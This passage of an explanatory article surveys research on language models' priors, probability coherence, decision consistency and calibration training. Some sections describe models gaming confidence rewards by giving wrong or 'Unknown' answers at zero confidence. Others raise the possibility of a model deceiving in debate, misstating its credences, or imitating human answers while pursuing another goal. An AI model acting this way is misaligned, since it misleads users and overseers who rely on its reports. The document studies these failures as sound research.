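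Daniel Kokotajlo objected that a random sample can still miss rare disasters. Suppose the network trains on N answers and then handles 10N questions, and each answer has a 1 in 10N chance of being catastrophic. The network has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method ensures only good average performance, and that rare failures need a separate solution.

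He also saw that searching for Z might be much harder than ordinary training, and that the forecasts might be worse than those of someone who had spent years practising on D. If the forecasts are much worse than an ordinary network's, people will have a strong incentive to use the ordinary network.

### Huskies on grass

Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, gives a simplified version of the proposal under a new name. Her example is a set of labelled dog photos in which every husky is standing on snow. In the new photos, some huskies are on grass. The people labelling the photos know about dogs in general but can't recognise the breeds.

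The rule "if the bottom half of the photo is mostly white, it's a husky" fits the labelled photos as well as the description "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". A network could easily learn the rule. A person who has never heard of huskies would find the description far more plausible, because breed names normally refer to dogs and not to backgrounds. Suppose the labellers give the description a prior of 0.1 and the rule a prior of 0.00001. Since the two fit the photos equally well, the description remains 10,000 times as probable as the rule. The labellers can then use the description to recognise a husky on grass, and a network can learn from their answers.

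For harder problems, Z may be too large for one person to read. Christiano suggests it could be a library that people consult with AI help. In a debate, for example, two models would argue about what Z implies for a question, each citing short passages, and a person would judge between them. In amplification, AI assistants would break a large question into pieces small enough for people to handle.

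Barnes also doubts that text can hold everything a network knows. A written guide to recognising objects from raw pixels would be extremely long, and it is unclear how to write one for protein folding. Z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People would judge whether the notes match the network's connections. If a neuron labelled as a husky detector responded to a snow detector but not to detectors for ears, tail or coat, they could reject the label.

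### Can people judge Z?

This alternative may be the only one. A year after his post, Christiano wrote that a Z good enough to compete with an ordinary network would probably have to look much like that network's weights. Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, reached the same view in 2022. If they are right, the proposal depends on people being able to understand the inside of a neural network, which is a large unsolved problem.

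*Notes on Learning the Prior* doubts that people could judge how plausible Z is as a whole, even if it is made of plain sentences. If Z contains a thousand independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is about 0.004%. A single false statement makes that chance zero. Real statements aren't independent, so people would also need to know how the statements depend on one another, but they can think about only a few statements at a time.

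A four-sided die shows why checking a few statements at a time isn't enough. Suppose the statements are "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4". Each has a probability of 1/2. Any two are both true only when the roll is 1, so each pair has a probability of 1/4, and so do all three together. If the last statement is instead "the roll is 2 or 3", each statement and each pair has the same probability as before, but all three can't be true together. A judge who looked only at pairs could therefore assign a probability of 1/4 to a Z that contradicts itself, and a dishonest model could exploit this in a debate. Researchers would need to know when such hidden contradictions arise, or to show that an honest opponent can always expose them.

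The search for Z may not be safe either. It rewards any text that people find plausible and that fits the data, so it could favour one that is persuasive but misleading. One of Christiano's commenters asked how an AI whose own prior might be dangerous could be trusted to find a safe one. Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, pointed out that the network in the last step is rewarded for generalising as people do, but could answer like a person merely as a means to some other goal, which was one of the dangers the proposal was meant to remove. Learning the prior could still stop a network from mistaking snow for huskies, but it offers little protection against a network that is trying to deceive. Barnes herself said in 2021 that nobody yet had a version that seemed likely to work.

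### Reading the priors of language models

To find out what priors language models already have, Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method that psychologists use on people. They told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If it answered 80, they drew a random age between 1 and 80, asked again with that age, and so on for 12 rounds. Each answer depends partly on the age in the question and partly on the model's prior over lifespans. If the model draws its answers at random from its posterior, the influence of the starting age fades and the answers come to follow the prior.

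The priors recovered from GPT-4 looked much like those of people in earlier experiments. For coins, most of GPT-4's answers ended up near 0% or 100% heads, as people's had.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found another explanation for the coin results. Suppose a model has no prior and repeats the proportion it has seen. If it sees 7 heads in 10 tosses, it predicts 70% heads. The researcher simulates ten new tosses at 70%, gets perhaps 8 heads, and the model predicts 80%. Eventually a round comes up all heads or all tails, and every later round does the same. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the model had a prior belief in completely biased coins.

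Changing the starting point exposes the error, because a real prior should emerge from any starting point. Cui and Yu tried this with six models. GPT-4o mini's results followed the starting point, as they would if it were repeating proportions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results were similar from every starting point and centred on a fair coin. All six models passed the test on lifespans. The method can therefore work, but only for some models on some questions.

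In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) infer a model's starting beliefs from the probabilities it gives to each possible answer. They showed three small open models random strings of letters and asked how many places someone had shifted each letter along the alphabet. The strings contained no evidence about the shift, yet all three models gave some shifts higher probabilities than others. One Gemma model gave a single small shift a much higher probability than the rest, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher shifts letters by three.

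They then asked questions about social groups without giving enough information to answer them. This Gemma model had similar scores for disability and religion on a standard measure of bias, but its recovered priors differed. It rarely answered "unknown" on disability, while on religion it usually did, and leaned towards the stereotype when it didn't. Because these prompts contain no evidence, the recovered prior is close to an average of the model's answers. It describes the model's default guess, but can't show whether the model would combine that guess with evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

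A model may not have one prior for each subject. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave models the same few data points with different descriptions of the underlying pattern. Correct descriptions improved the models' predictions and wrong ones made them worse. *AutoElicit* (2024) raises the possibility that the prior a model gives when prompted differs from the one it uses to predict from examples, and proposes a way to compare them.

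A user can know what prior a system is using if a language model writes one down and ordinary statistics handles the updating. *LLM-Prior* (2025) does this with verbal descriptions of a coin. Given a description of someone quite confident that the coin was fair, the model produced a prior equivalent to having already seen four heads and four tails. After 8 heads in 10 real tosses, the most probable rate of heads was 12 out of 18, or about 67%, compared with 80% from the tosses alone. Anyone who thinks this prior is too strong can change the counts and see how the estimate changes, which nobody can yet do with the prior in a network's weights.

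## Do language models' stated probabilities behave like beliefs?

Nobody can yet read a prior off a network's weights, so the easiest way to find out what a language model believes is to ask it. A user can ask how likely a factory is to close, and the model replies with a number, its stated probability. But language models learn to produce plausible text, so the number may be unconnected to anything else the model writes or does. If stated probabilities are credences, a model's answers to related questions should roughly obey the probability axioms, and its decisions should depend on those answers. Researchers tested both predictions in 2026.

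### The whole and its parts

The walker worked out her credence in dark clouds by adding up two cases, rain and no rain. This is an example of the law of total probability. If exactly one of several possibilities z is true, then

P(X) = the sum of P(z) × P(X | z) over every possibility z.

An agent is incoherent if it gives one number for X directly and its other answers imply a different one.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven language models obey this law. In one item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the prompt includes the sources' track records. The model has to give the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful, and the probability of closure if the newspaper is careful and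 if it is careless. The correct answers are 0.307 for closure, 0.258 for the newspaper being careful, 0.114 for closure if it is careful, and 0.374 for closure if it is careless. These satisfy the law because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation so that the model couldn't see its other answers and make them match.

Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the implied one in log-odds. The odds of a claim with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has about 1, and 90% has about 2.2. On this scale, moving from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as moving from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds. If a model gave the closure a probability of 35% and its other answers implied 30.7%, the gap would be about 0.2.

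| Model | Mean gap | Gap that persists across wordings (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

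The two most coherent models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. All seven models were nearly exact on the synthetic items that stated every number. The gaps were largest when an item linked several claims and described its sources with words like "usually" instead of numbers. On those items, the mean gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

A gap can appear because a model's answers change with the wording of the question, or because its judgements conflict under any wording. To separate these causes, Potash asked some items in three wordings. Gaps of +0.4, −0.4 and 0 for one item average to zero, so the wording explains them, while gaps of +0.4, +0.5 and +0.3 show a conflict that persists across wordings. The last column of the table estimates the size of the conflict after removing the noise from wording. The estimate gives extra weight to large gaps, which raises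 DeepSeek's figure above its mean because DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and far off on a few.

GLM and Gemini have the same mean gap, but more of Gemini's persists. Averaging several answers to the same question would probably remove much of GLM's incoherence but leave Gemini's answers inconsistent. This matters for a system that chains many judgements together, as the proposed Scientist AI would. When a model reasoned at greater length about one wording of a question than another, its answers were no more coherent.

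Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62), so a user could use the gap to spot unreliable answers without knowing the right ones. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, since two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A user also can't tell from the gap alone which number is wrong. When the gap was above 0.5, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

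The sample is small. The models had 95 items in common, five of which tested a different rule about cause and effect, and the estimates of persistent incoherence come from only 57 items. The models also ran at different reasoning settings. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were clearly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku, but the order in the middle of the table could easily change with more data.

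### A Dutch book against a model

A model that passes one check may fail another. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied every check on a set of questions at once by looking for a Dutch book against the model's answers. They showed 60 days of a stock's returns to 15 models, divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges, and asked for the probability of each range and each combination of ranges. This made 14 questions, each asked in a separate conversation. They then computed the bets with the largest guaranteed profit.

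In one case, a model gave a stock a 40.00% probability of a small fall, 38.33% of a small rise, and 81.67% of "a small fall or a small rise", although the first two add up to only 78.33%. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if its outcome happens, and the model trades tickets at its stated probabilities. A bookmaker could buy a ticket on each of the first two outcomes from the model and sell it a ticket on the third. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, and the bookmaker keeps 3.3 cents, or 1.1 cents per ticket. The profit per ticket also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. The smallest adjustment that makes them coherent is to raise each of the first two by 1.1 percentage points and lower the third by 1.1.

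The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B. Adding the sentence "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made its answers less coherent. Some irrelevant notes had much larger effects, such as one from a user who admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. Chance wasn't the main cause, because 95% of the answers were identical when the researchers asked five times. When they put all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared.

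GPT-OSS-120B can therefore give probabilities that are consistent with each other when it is given all the questions together, but it doesn't do so reliably when it is given them one at a time. This suggests that it works out a probability for each question rather than looking it up in a stored set of credences. However, the experiment with the prompts covered only one model and one kind of forecast.

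### Calibrated but incoherent

The forecaster who said 70% every day was calibrated but uninformative. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses a similar example to show that calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and always reports 60% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated. But it would give 60% to each of two incompatible answers to the same question, and the total of 120% breaks the probability axioms.

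In one test, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model answered each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times and, after each answer, gave the probability that it was correct. The model often gave several different answers to the same question, each with a probability close to 1. The probabilities of the different answers to a question should have added up to 1, but their sum differed from 1 by about 5 on average.

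They also used two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of *Fight Club* born?" "Where was David Fincher born?" is the same question with the first step done, so it should be easier. When the researchers measured confidence by how many of the model's 16 answers agreed, it was lower on the easier question in 31% of cases. With stated probabilities the figure was only 4.9%, but nearly all the stated probabilities were close to 100%, which left little room for a difference.

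The 31% probably overstates the incoherence. Someone who wrongly thinks Steven Spielberg directed *Fight Club* may be confident about where the director was born, and may reasonably become less confident on learning that David Fincher directed it. The figure is also based on agreement between repeated answers from one model, which may not be the same as the model's credence.

The way researchers get a probability from a model can change how consistent its probabilities are. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model 160 short texts, each with exactly one of three labels. They asked whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Their sum was off by an average of 0.12 when the model stated the probabilities in writing, and by 0.29 when the researchers used the probabilities it gave to "yes"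 and "no" as its next word.

The errors also went in opposite directions. The next-word probabilities favoured "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. The written probabilities rarely did this, and were more likely to favour "yes" to both. Since the same model looks too reluctant to agree by one method and too willing by the other, at least one method must be a poor measure of its credences, if it has any.

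### Human incoherence

People break the axioms too. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call the mistake the conjunction fallacy.

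People's probabilities for a claim and its denial tend to add up to about 1, but their probabilities for three or more exhaustive possibilities tend to add up to more than 1. Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater explain such patterns by supposing that people imagine a few cases, count them, and adjust the result towards 50% because the sample is small. Suppose someone imagines 10 cases and adds one extra success and one extra failure to the count. A possibility that comes up in a third of the cases then gets, on average, a probability of (3.33 + 1) / 12, or 0.36. Three such probabilities add up to 1.08. For a claim and its denial, the adjustments cancel out, so the probabilities add up to 1.

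Zhu and Griffiths found similar patterns in language models in a 2024 paper, separate from their work on priors. Newer results are more mixed, and the models tested don't seem to share one human-like bias. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, which is more than 1, as a person's might be. The Qwen model's next-word probabilities added up to only 0.71. In Potash's experiment, Haiku tended to give a combination of claims a higher probability than its other answers implied, which resembles the Linda mistake, but Gemini tended to give it a lower one.

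People have beliefs without being perfectly coherent, so perfect coherence isn't necessary for having them. For someone who relies on a model, it is more useful to ask whether its probabilities are good enough to explain what it does.

### Do the numbers account for the decisions?

The hospital in the first section needed to know whether a wrong credence or a wrong weight had caused its program's bad advice. If the program were a language model, the doctors could ask it how probable a heart attack was, but the answer would help only if it reflected what had caused the model to give that advice.

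In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests of whether a model's stated probabilities behave like beliefs. They give a model a patient's details and ask for the probability that the patient has a certain illness. In a separate conversation, they give it the same details and ask it to diagnose the illness, rule it out, or defer. They then compare both responses with whether the patient had the illness.

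The independence test checks whether a model's decision depends on information missing from its stated probability. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% chance of heart disease. It diagnoses the disease in 30 of them, and 12 of those 30 (40%) turn out to have it, compared with 8 of the other 70 (about 11%). The model must have detected some difference between the two groups that its stated 20% did not reflect.

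The researchers can run this test without knowing the model's utility function. If that function heavily penalized missed illnesses, the model would diagnose more of the 100 patients. If the model chose partly at random, it would diagnose some and not others. But if its credence was really 20% for every patient, neither the penalty nor the randomness would help it pick out the sick ones.

This reasoning assumes that the model's values depend only on the decision and on whether the patient is ill. Suppose instead that a model treats a missed illness as worse in older patients, so it diagnoses them more readily. If, among patients it gives a 20% chance of illness, the older ones are ill more often than that and the younger ones less often, then the patients it diagnoses will be ill more often than those it doesn't, even though 20% was its actual credence. Yamin and colleagues make the assumption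 because, without it, someone could explain any pattern of decisions by inventing suitable values.

The monotonicity test checks that decisions move with the stated probability. Let p be the probability that the patient is ill. The expected utility of an action is

utility if well + p × (utility if ill − utility if well).

We can call the difference in brackets the action's stake in illness. When p rises, actions with a higher stake gain more, so a model should choose them more often. Diagnosing the illness normally has a higher stake than ruling it out, but an observer may not know how the stake of deferring compares with those two.

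The researchers therefore use a computer to search for stakes that fit. They divide patients into five groups by the model's stated probability and compare the average stake of its choices in each group. Suppose the computer tries 1 for diagnosing, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling out. In a group with low probabilities, the model diagnoses 10% of patients, defers on 30% and rules out illness in 60%, so the average is 0.25. In the next group up, the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%, and the average is 0.5. The model fails only if, whatever the stakes, the average falls between some group and the next. The margin is the smallest change in the average from one group to the next, under the stakes that make that smallest change as large as possible. A negative margin means that the model fails.

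### Four medical settings

Yamin and colleagues used real patient data on heart disease and diabetes, and cases of fever and crying in children simulated from an expert's models. They tested three 2025 models on 200 cases in each setting: GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout.

All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the independence test. To see how much this mattered, the researchers trained a program to predict illness from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. If the stated probability had contained all the model's information about the illness, adding the decision wouldn't have improved the predictions.

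| Setting | Drop in prediction error when the decision is added (95% interval) | Average monotonicity margin |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 16.3% (11.8 to 20.9) | 0.099 |
| Diabetes | 7.7% (−4.9 to 20.4) | 0.010 |
| Crying | 5.2% (0.0 to 10.5) | 0.118 |
| Fever | 2.1% (0.3 to 3.9) | 0.073 |

The average drop was about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and 15% for Llama. In some combinations of model and task, such as GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, the decision added nothing. The stated probabilities therefore left something out in general, but often not much.

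The models did better on monotonicity. In 9 of the 16 combinations, their decisions clearly shifted with the stated probability. In another 6, the shift between some groups was not clearly different from zero. Only one, Llama on fever, clearly failed.

In the same experiments, the models usually broke the law of total probability by more than a simple statistical program did. A model that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on the test of that law. This is possible because a decision depends on the model's credence at that moment, whether or not it is consistent with the model's other credences.

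Newer models appear more consistent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 16 prompts for each of 500 cases from kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked for probabilities in some prompts and decisions in others. They then tried to explain all of a model's responses to a case with a single number, the model's inferred belief.

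When one of the most capable models responded differently to two cases, predictions based on its inferred belief put the cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time. For the best models, a single stated probability recovered more than 90% of this predictive power. The stated probability did much worse for weak models, whose responses were also harder to explain with any single number.

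Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision in three ways. They told a model to act if the probability was above a third, told it that missing an event was twice as bad as a false alarm, or told it that acting was a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. An agent that maximizes expected utility should act above a third in all three cases. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was described as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models the researchers compared closely, showed little of this effect and came closest to the threshold it was given.

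### Are these credences?

Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both of their tests, nobody can distinguish its behaviour on the tested cases from that of a roughly rational agent whose credences are the stated probabilities. This doesn't mean that the model reported its credences truthfully, because a model that halved every credence before stating it would also pass. Such a model might diagnose illness whenever it said 10%, when its real credence was 20%, and an observer would conclude only that it gave great weight to avoiding missed illness. The tests can't rule this out because they leave the utility function open. A later section discusses the general problem.

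If a model halved its probabilities when stating them, giving it a threshold for acting, as Smolin and Wilder did, could expose the halving. A model told to act when the probability exceeds a third would start acting when its stated probability was only a sixth. But if it also based its decisions on the halved numbers, its behaviour would match them. Only a comparison with the facts would then reveal the error, which might look unintentional.

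Philosophers disagree about whether having beliefs requires anything more than the right behaviour. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply a view like David Lewis's to language models, on which a system has beliefs if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this view, Smolin and Wilder's results are direct evidence that capable models have credences, at least in the areas they tested. Smolin and Wilder point out that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have credences.

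Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that when researchers say a model is 75% confident, they usually mean that it has a mental state, of the same kind as a person's, that helps cause its behaviour. Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have such states, but consider the evidence inconclusive. A model's reports of its own confidence are weak evidence, because it learned to imitate people who report theirs. Its abilities are better evidence, but they might come from statistical patterns in language rather than from such states.

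Keeling and Street also doubt that the usual measurements would find credences even if models have them. A stated probability comes from a random draw, so the model might have given a different number. If the question is repeated many times, the spread of answers depends on a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. A model that answers "yes" 75% of the time at a temperature of 1 would do so 90% of the time at 0.5 and about 63% of the time at 2, but changing the setting shouldn't change what the model believes. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, as in training, but say there is still no good account of why the frequency of an answer should match a credence.

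They wrote before the 2026 experiments, which partly answer them. A stated probability that predicts a model's decisions in separate conversations can't be just an arbitrary draw. But the experiments don't show what inside the model connects the stated probability to the decisions.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that something inside a model counts as a belief to the extent that it meets four conditions. It should be accurate on matters where the model ought to know the truth, it should be coherent, and it should work the same way across subjects, from geography to arithmetic. The model should also use it to produce its output.

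They think no single condition is enough. For example, a model could track whether most Westerners believe a claim, and this may match the truth on every claim a researcher tests. In earlier work, they examined a program that other researchers had trained to read beliefs from a model's internal activity. It was right more than 80% of the time on simple facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not". It had probably learned something other than truth.

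Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it. They find the activity that seems to mark a sentence as true, replace it with the pattern for a false one, and see whether the model's answers get worse in the way a false belief would make them. Behavioural tests can't provide this evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs, partly because language models did little besides produce text and couldn't be paid for good forecasts. Yamin and colleagues' tests need no payment, and Smolin and Wilder got consistent results from behaviour alone, so there is less reason for this doubt than there was in 2024.

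Even if language models have credences, it isn't obvious what has them. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The belief may therefore belong partly to a single conversation, and the probability a model gives in one conversation may not be the one that guides its decision in another.

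## How are models trained and tested for calibration?

A model can have coherent probabilities that guide its decisions and still be wrong about the facts. To test this, researchers ask it many questions with known answers. For each answer, the model states its confidence, the probability that the answer is right. The researchers then compare these probabilities with how often the model was right.

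### Calibration error

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 20 points |
| 10% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.14, so the model's confidence is off by 14 percentage points on average. Real models state many different confidence levels, so researchers sort the answers into bins, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers.

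A bin with few answers provides little evidence about calibration. If the single answer at 10% had been right, the bin's gap would have been 90 points, although a calibrated model is right on one such answer in ten. A model can also achieve a low calibration error without distinguishing likely answers from unlikely ones, as the forecaster who announced 70% every day did. If this model had assigned 60% to every answer, its calibration error would have been zero.

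### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is harder to cheat. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. The ten answers in the table have a Brier score of 0.20, while saying 60% every time would have scored 0.24.

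Suppose a model's credence in its answer is p and it states q. Its expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the term (q − p)² depends on the model's stated probability q, and it is smallest when q equals the model's credence p. A model therefore minimises its expected penalty by stating its true credence, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. For a model with a credence of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 if it states 0.7 and 0.30 if it states 1.

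Squaring matters because a penalty equal to the plain distance between the confidence and the outcome would reward exaggeration. The honest model's expected penalty would be 0.42, while the expected penalty for the one claiming certainty would be 0.30.

The other term, p(1 − p), is 0.25 for a credence of 0.5 and 0.09 for a credence of 0.9. A model that learns enough to move from 0.5 to 0.9 can therefore expect a better score, so the Brier score rewards informativeness as well as calibration.

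The same algebra works if p is the share of similar answers that turn out to be right. This second reading is the one that matters in training, because the reward depends on the facts, not on what the model believes.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Language models can learn to state calibrated confidences. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to add phrases such as "90% confidence" to its answers, and the numbers were well calibrated. But the usual way of training models to reason hinders calibration.

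In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes rewarded responses more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model is rewarded more on average for guessing than for admitting ignorance. The reward also ignores how confident the model sounds. A lucky guess stated with certainty earns as much as a careful answer, and a wrong answer is not penalized more for sounding certain.

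Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to the reward. The model states a confidence q with its answer and earns

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

A right answer at 90% earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong one at 10% loses only 0.01.

The model maximises its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance and 0.16 for one with a 40% chance. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of zero, is perfectly calibrated but gets a reward of 0.

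Not every proper scoring rule has this property. A common alternative uses logarithms, so that a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). Stating the true p is still the best choice of confidence, but at p = 0.3 the expected reward is

0.3 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.7 ≈ −0.31.

A knowingly wrong answer with zero confidence earns ln 1 = 0, so the model does better by giving one whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. The logarithmic penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 1, while the bonus for a right answer stays at 1. Damani and colleagues prove that a scoring rule with bounded penalties avoids this problem if the bonus is large enough.

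In one study, researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
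|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error a model with that accuracy would have if it always claimed certainty. Its confidence also didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When one of each was picked at random, the right answer had the higher confidence only half the time. With the new reward, it had the higher confidence 69% of the time.

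The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of question. An error of 0.21 is less than half of 0.46, but a user who sees "80%" on an unfamiliar kind of question still can't assume that figure is accurate.

The new reward can also reduce accuracy. The proof shows that the best possible model loses none, but training may not find that model. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, October 2026) retested the method on mathematics. The same Qwen model got 54.8% right, compared with 56.9% when trained only for correctness, and a Llama model got 52.1%, compared with 59.5%. Lee and Lee also had the models state their confidence in their reasoning, and penalised confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. This recovered most of the Qwen model's loss and a little over half of the Llama model's.

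### Models that learn to give up

Damani and colleagues showed that a badly designed reward could favour giving up. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026), Tan, Lin and colleagues found that models do learn to give up on ordinary datasets, and named this confidence reward hacking. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards on a similar set of questions with missing paragraphs, and compared its accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions.

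| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With no reward for correctness, the model learned to answer wrongly every time, because a wrong answer with zero confidence has a perfect Brier score. When correctness is rewarded but the squared error is doubled, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of at most p − 2p(1 − p). This is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns zero. As expected, the model lost the largest share of its accuracy on hard questions. Some of its replies were "Unknown" with a confidence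 of 0.

On one set of mathematics problems, the model trained with the doubled penalty got almost nothing right, even on easy problems that it could otherwise solve 53% of the time. Its chance of solving some of those easy problems must have been above the one-half threshold, so it gave up on questions where answering would have earned more. Someone might still prefer "Unknown" to an answer with a 20% chance of being right.

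On another set of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty did almost no harm, so an engineer who tested it only there would have thought it safe. Tan and colleagues leave open why hacking appears on some datasets and not others, which is a good reason to prefer a reward that is proven safe. They also found that cutting the logarithmic penalty to about a fifth of its size prevented the hacking.

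They connect these rewards to a quiz proposed by Adam Kalai and colleagues, in which admitting ignorance can be the better choice. The quiz sets a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t). At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%.

Now suppose the model states a confidence first, and a computer then draws the threshold at random. The answer counts if the confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise the model scores 0, as it would for saying it doesn't know. If the computer draws each threshold t with a weight of 2(1 − t), which favours low thresholds, the average score equals the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Some other weights give rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, and models trained on these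 tended to state lower confidences. A designer can therefore choose weights that discourage whichever error matters more, without giving the model an incentive to answer wrongly.

A single answer with a stated confidence also leaves out other answers that might be true. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the reward to several answers. For a patient who is coughing blood and has a fever, their model might give tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. On a set of medical cases, its lists of three contained more correct diagnoses than three separate attempts by a model trained to give one answer. But its first choice was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The lists may therefore be more useful to a doctor deciding which tests to order than to a patient who wants one answer.

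### The probability of the next word

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, but Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that these need not match the probabilities of the events the words describe. A model may therefore need training to state how probable an event is.

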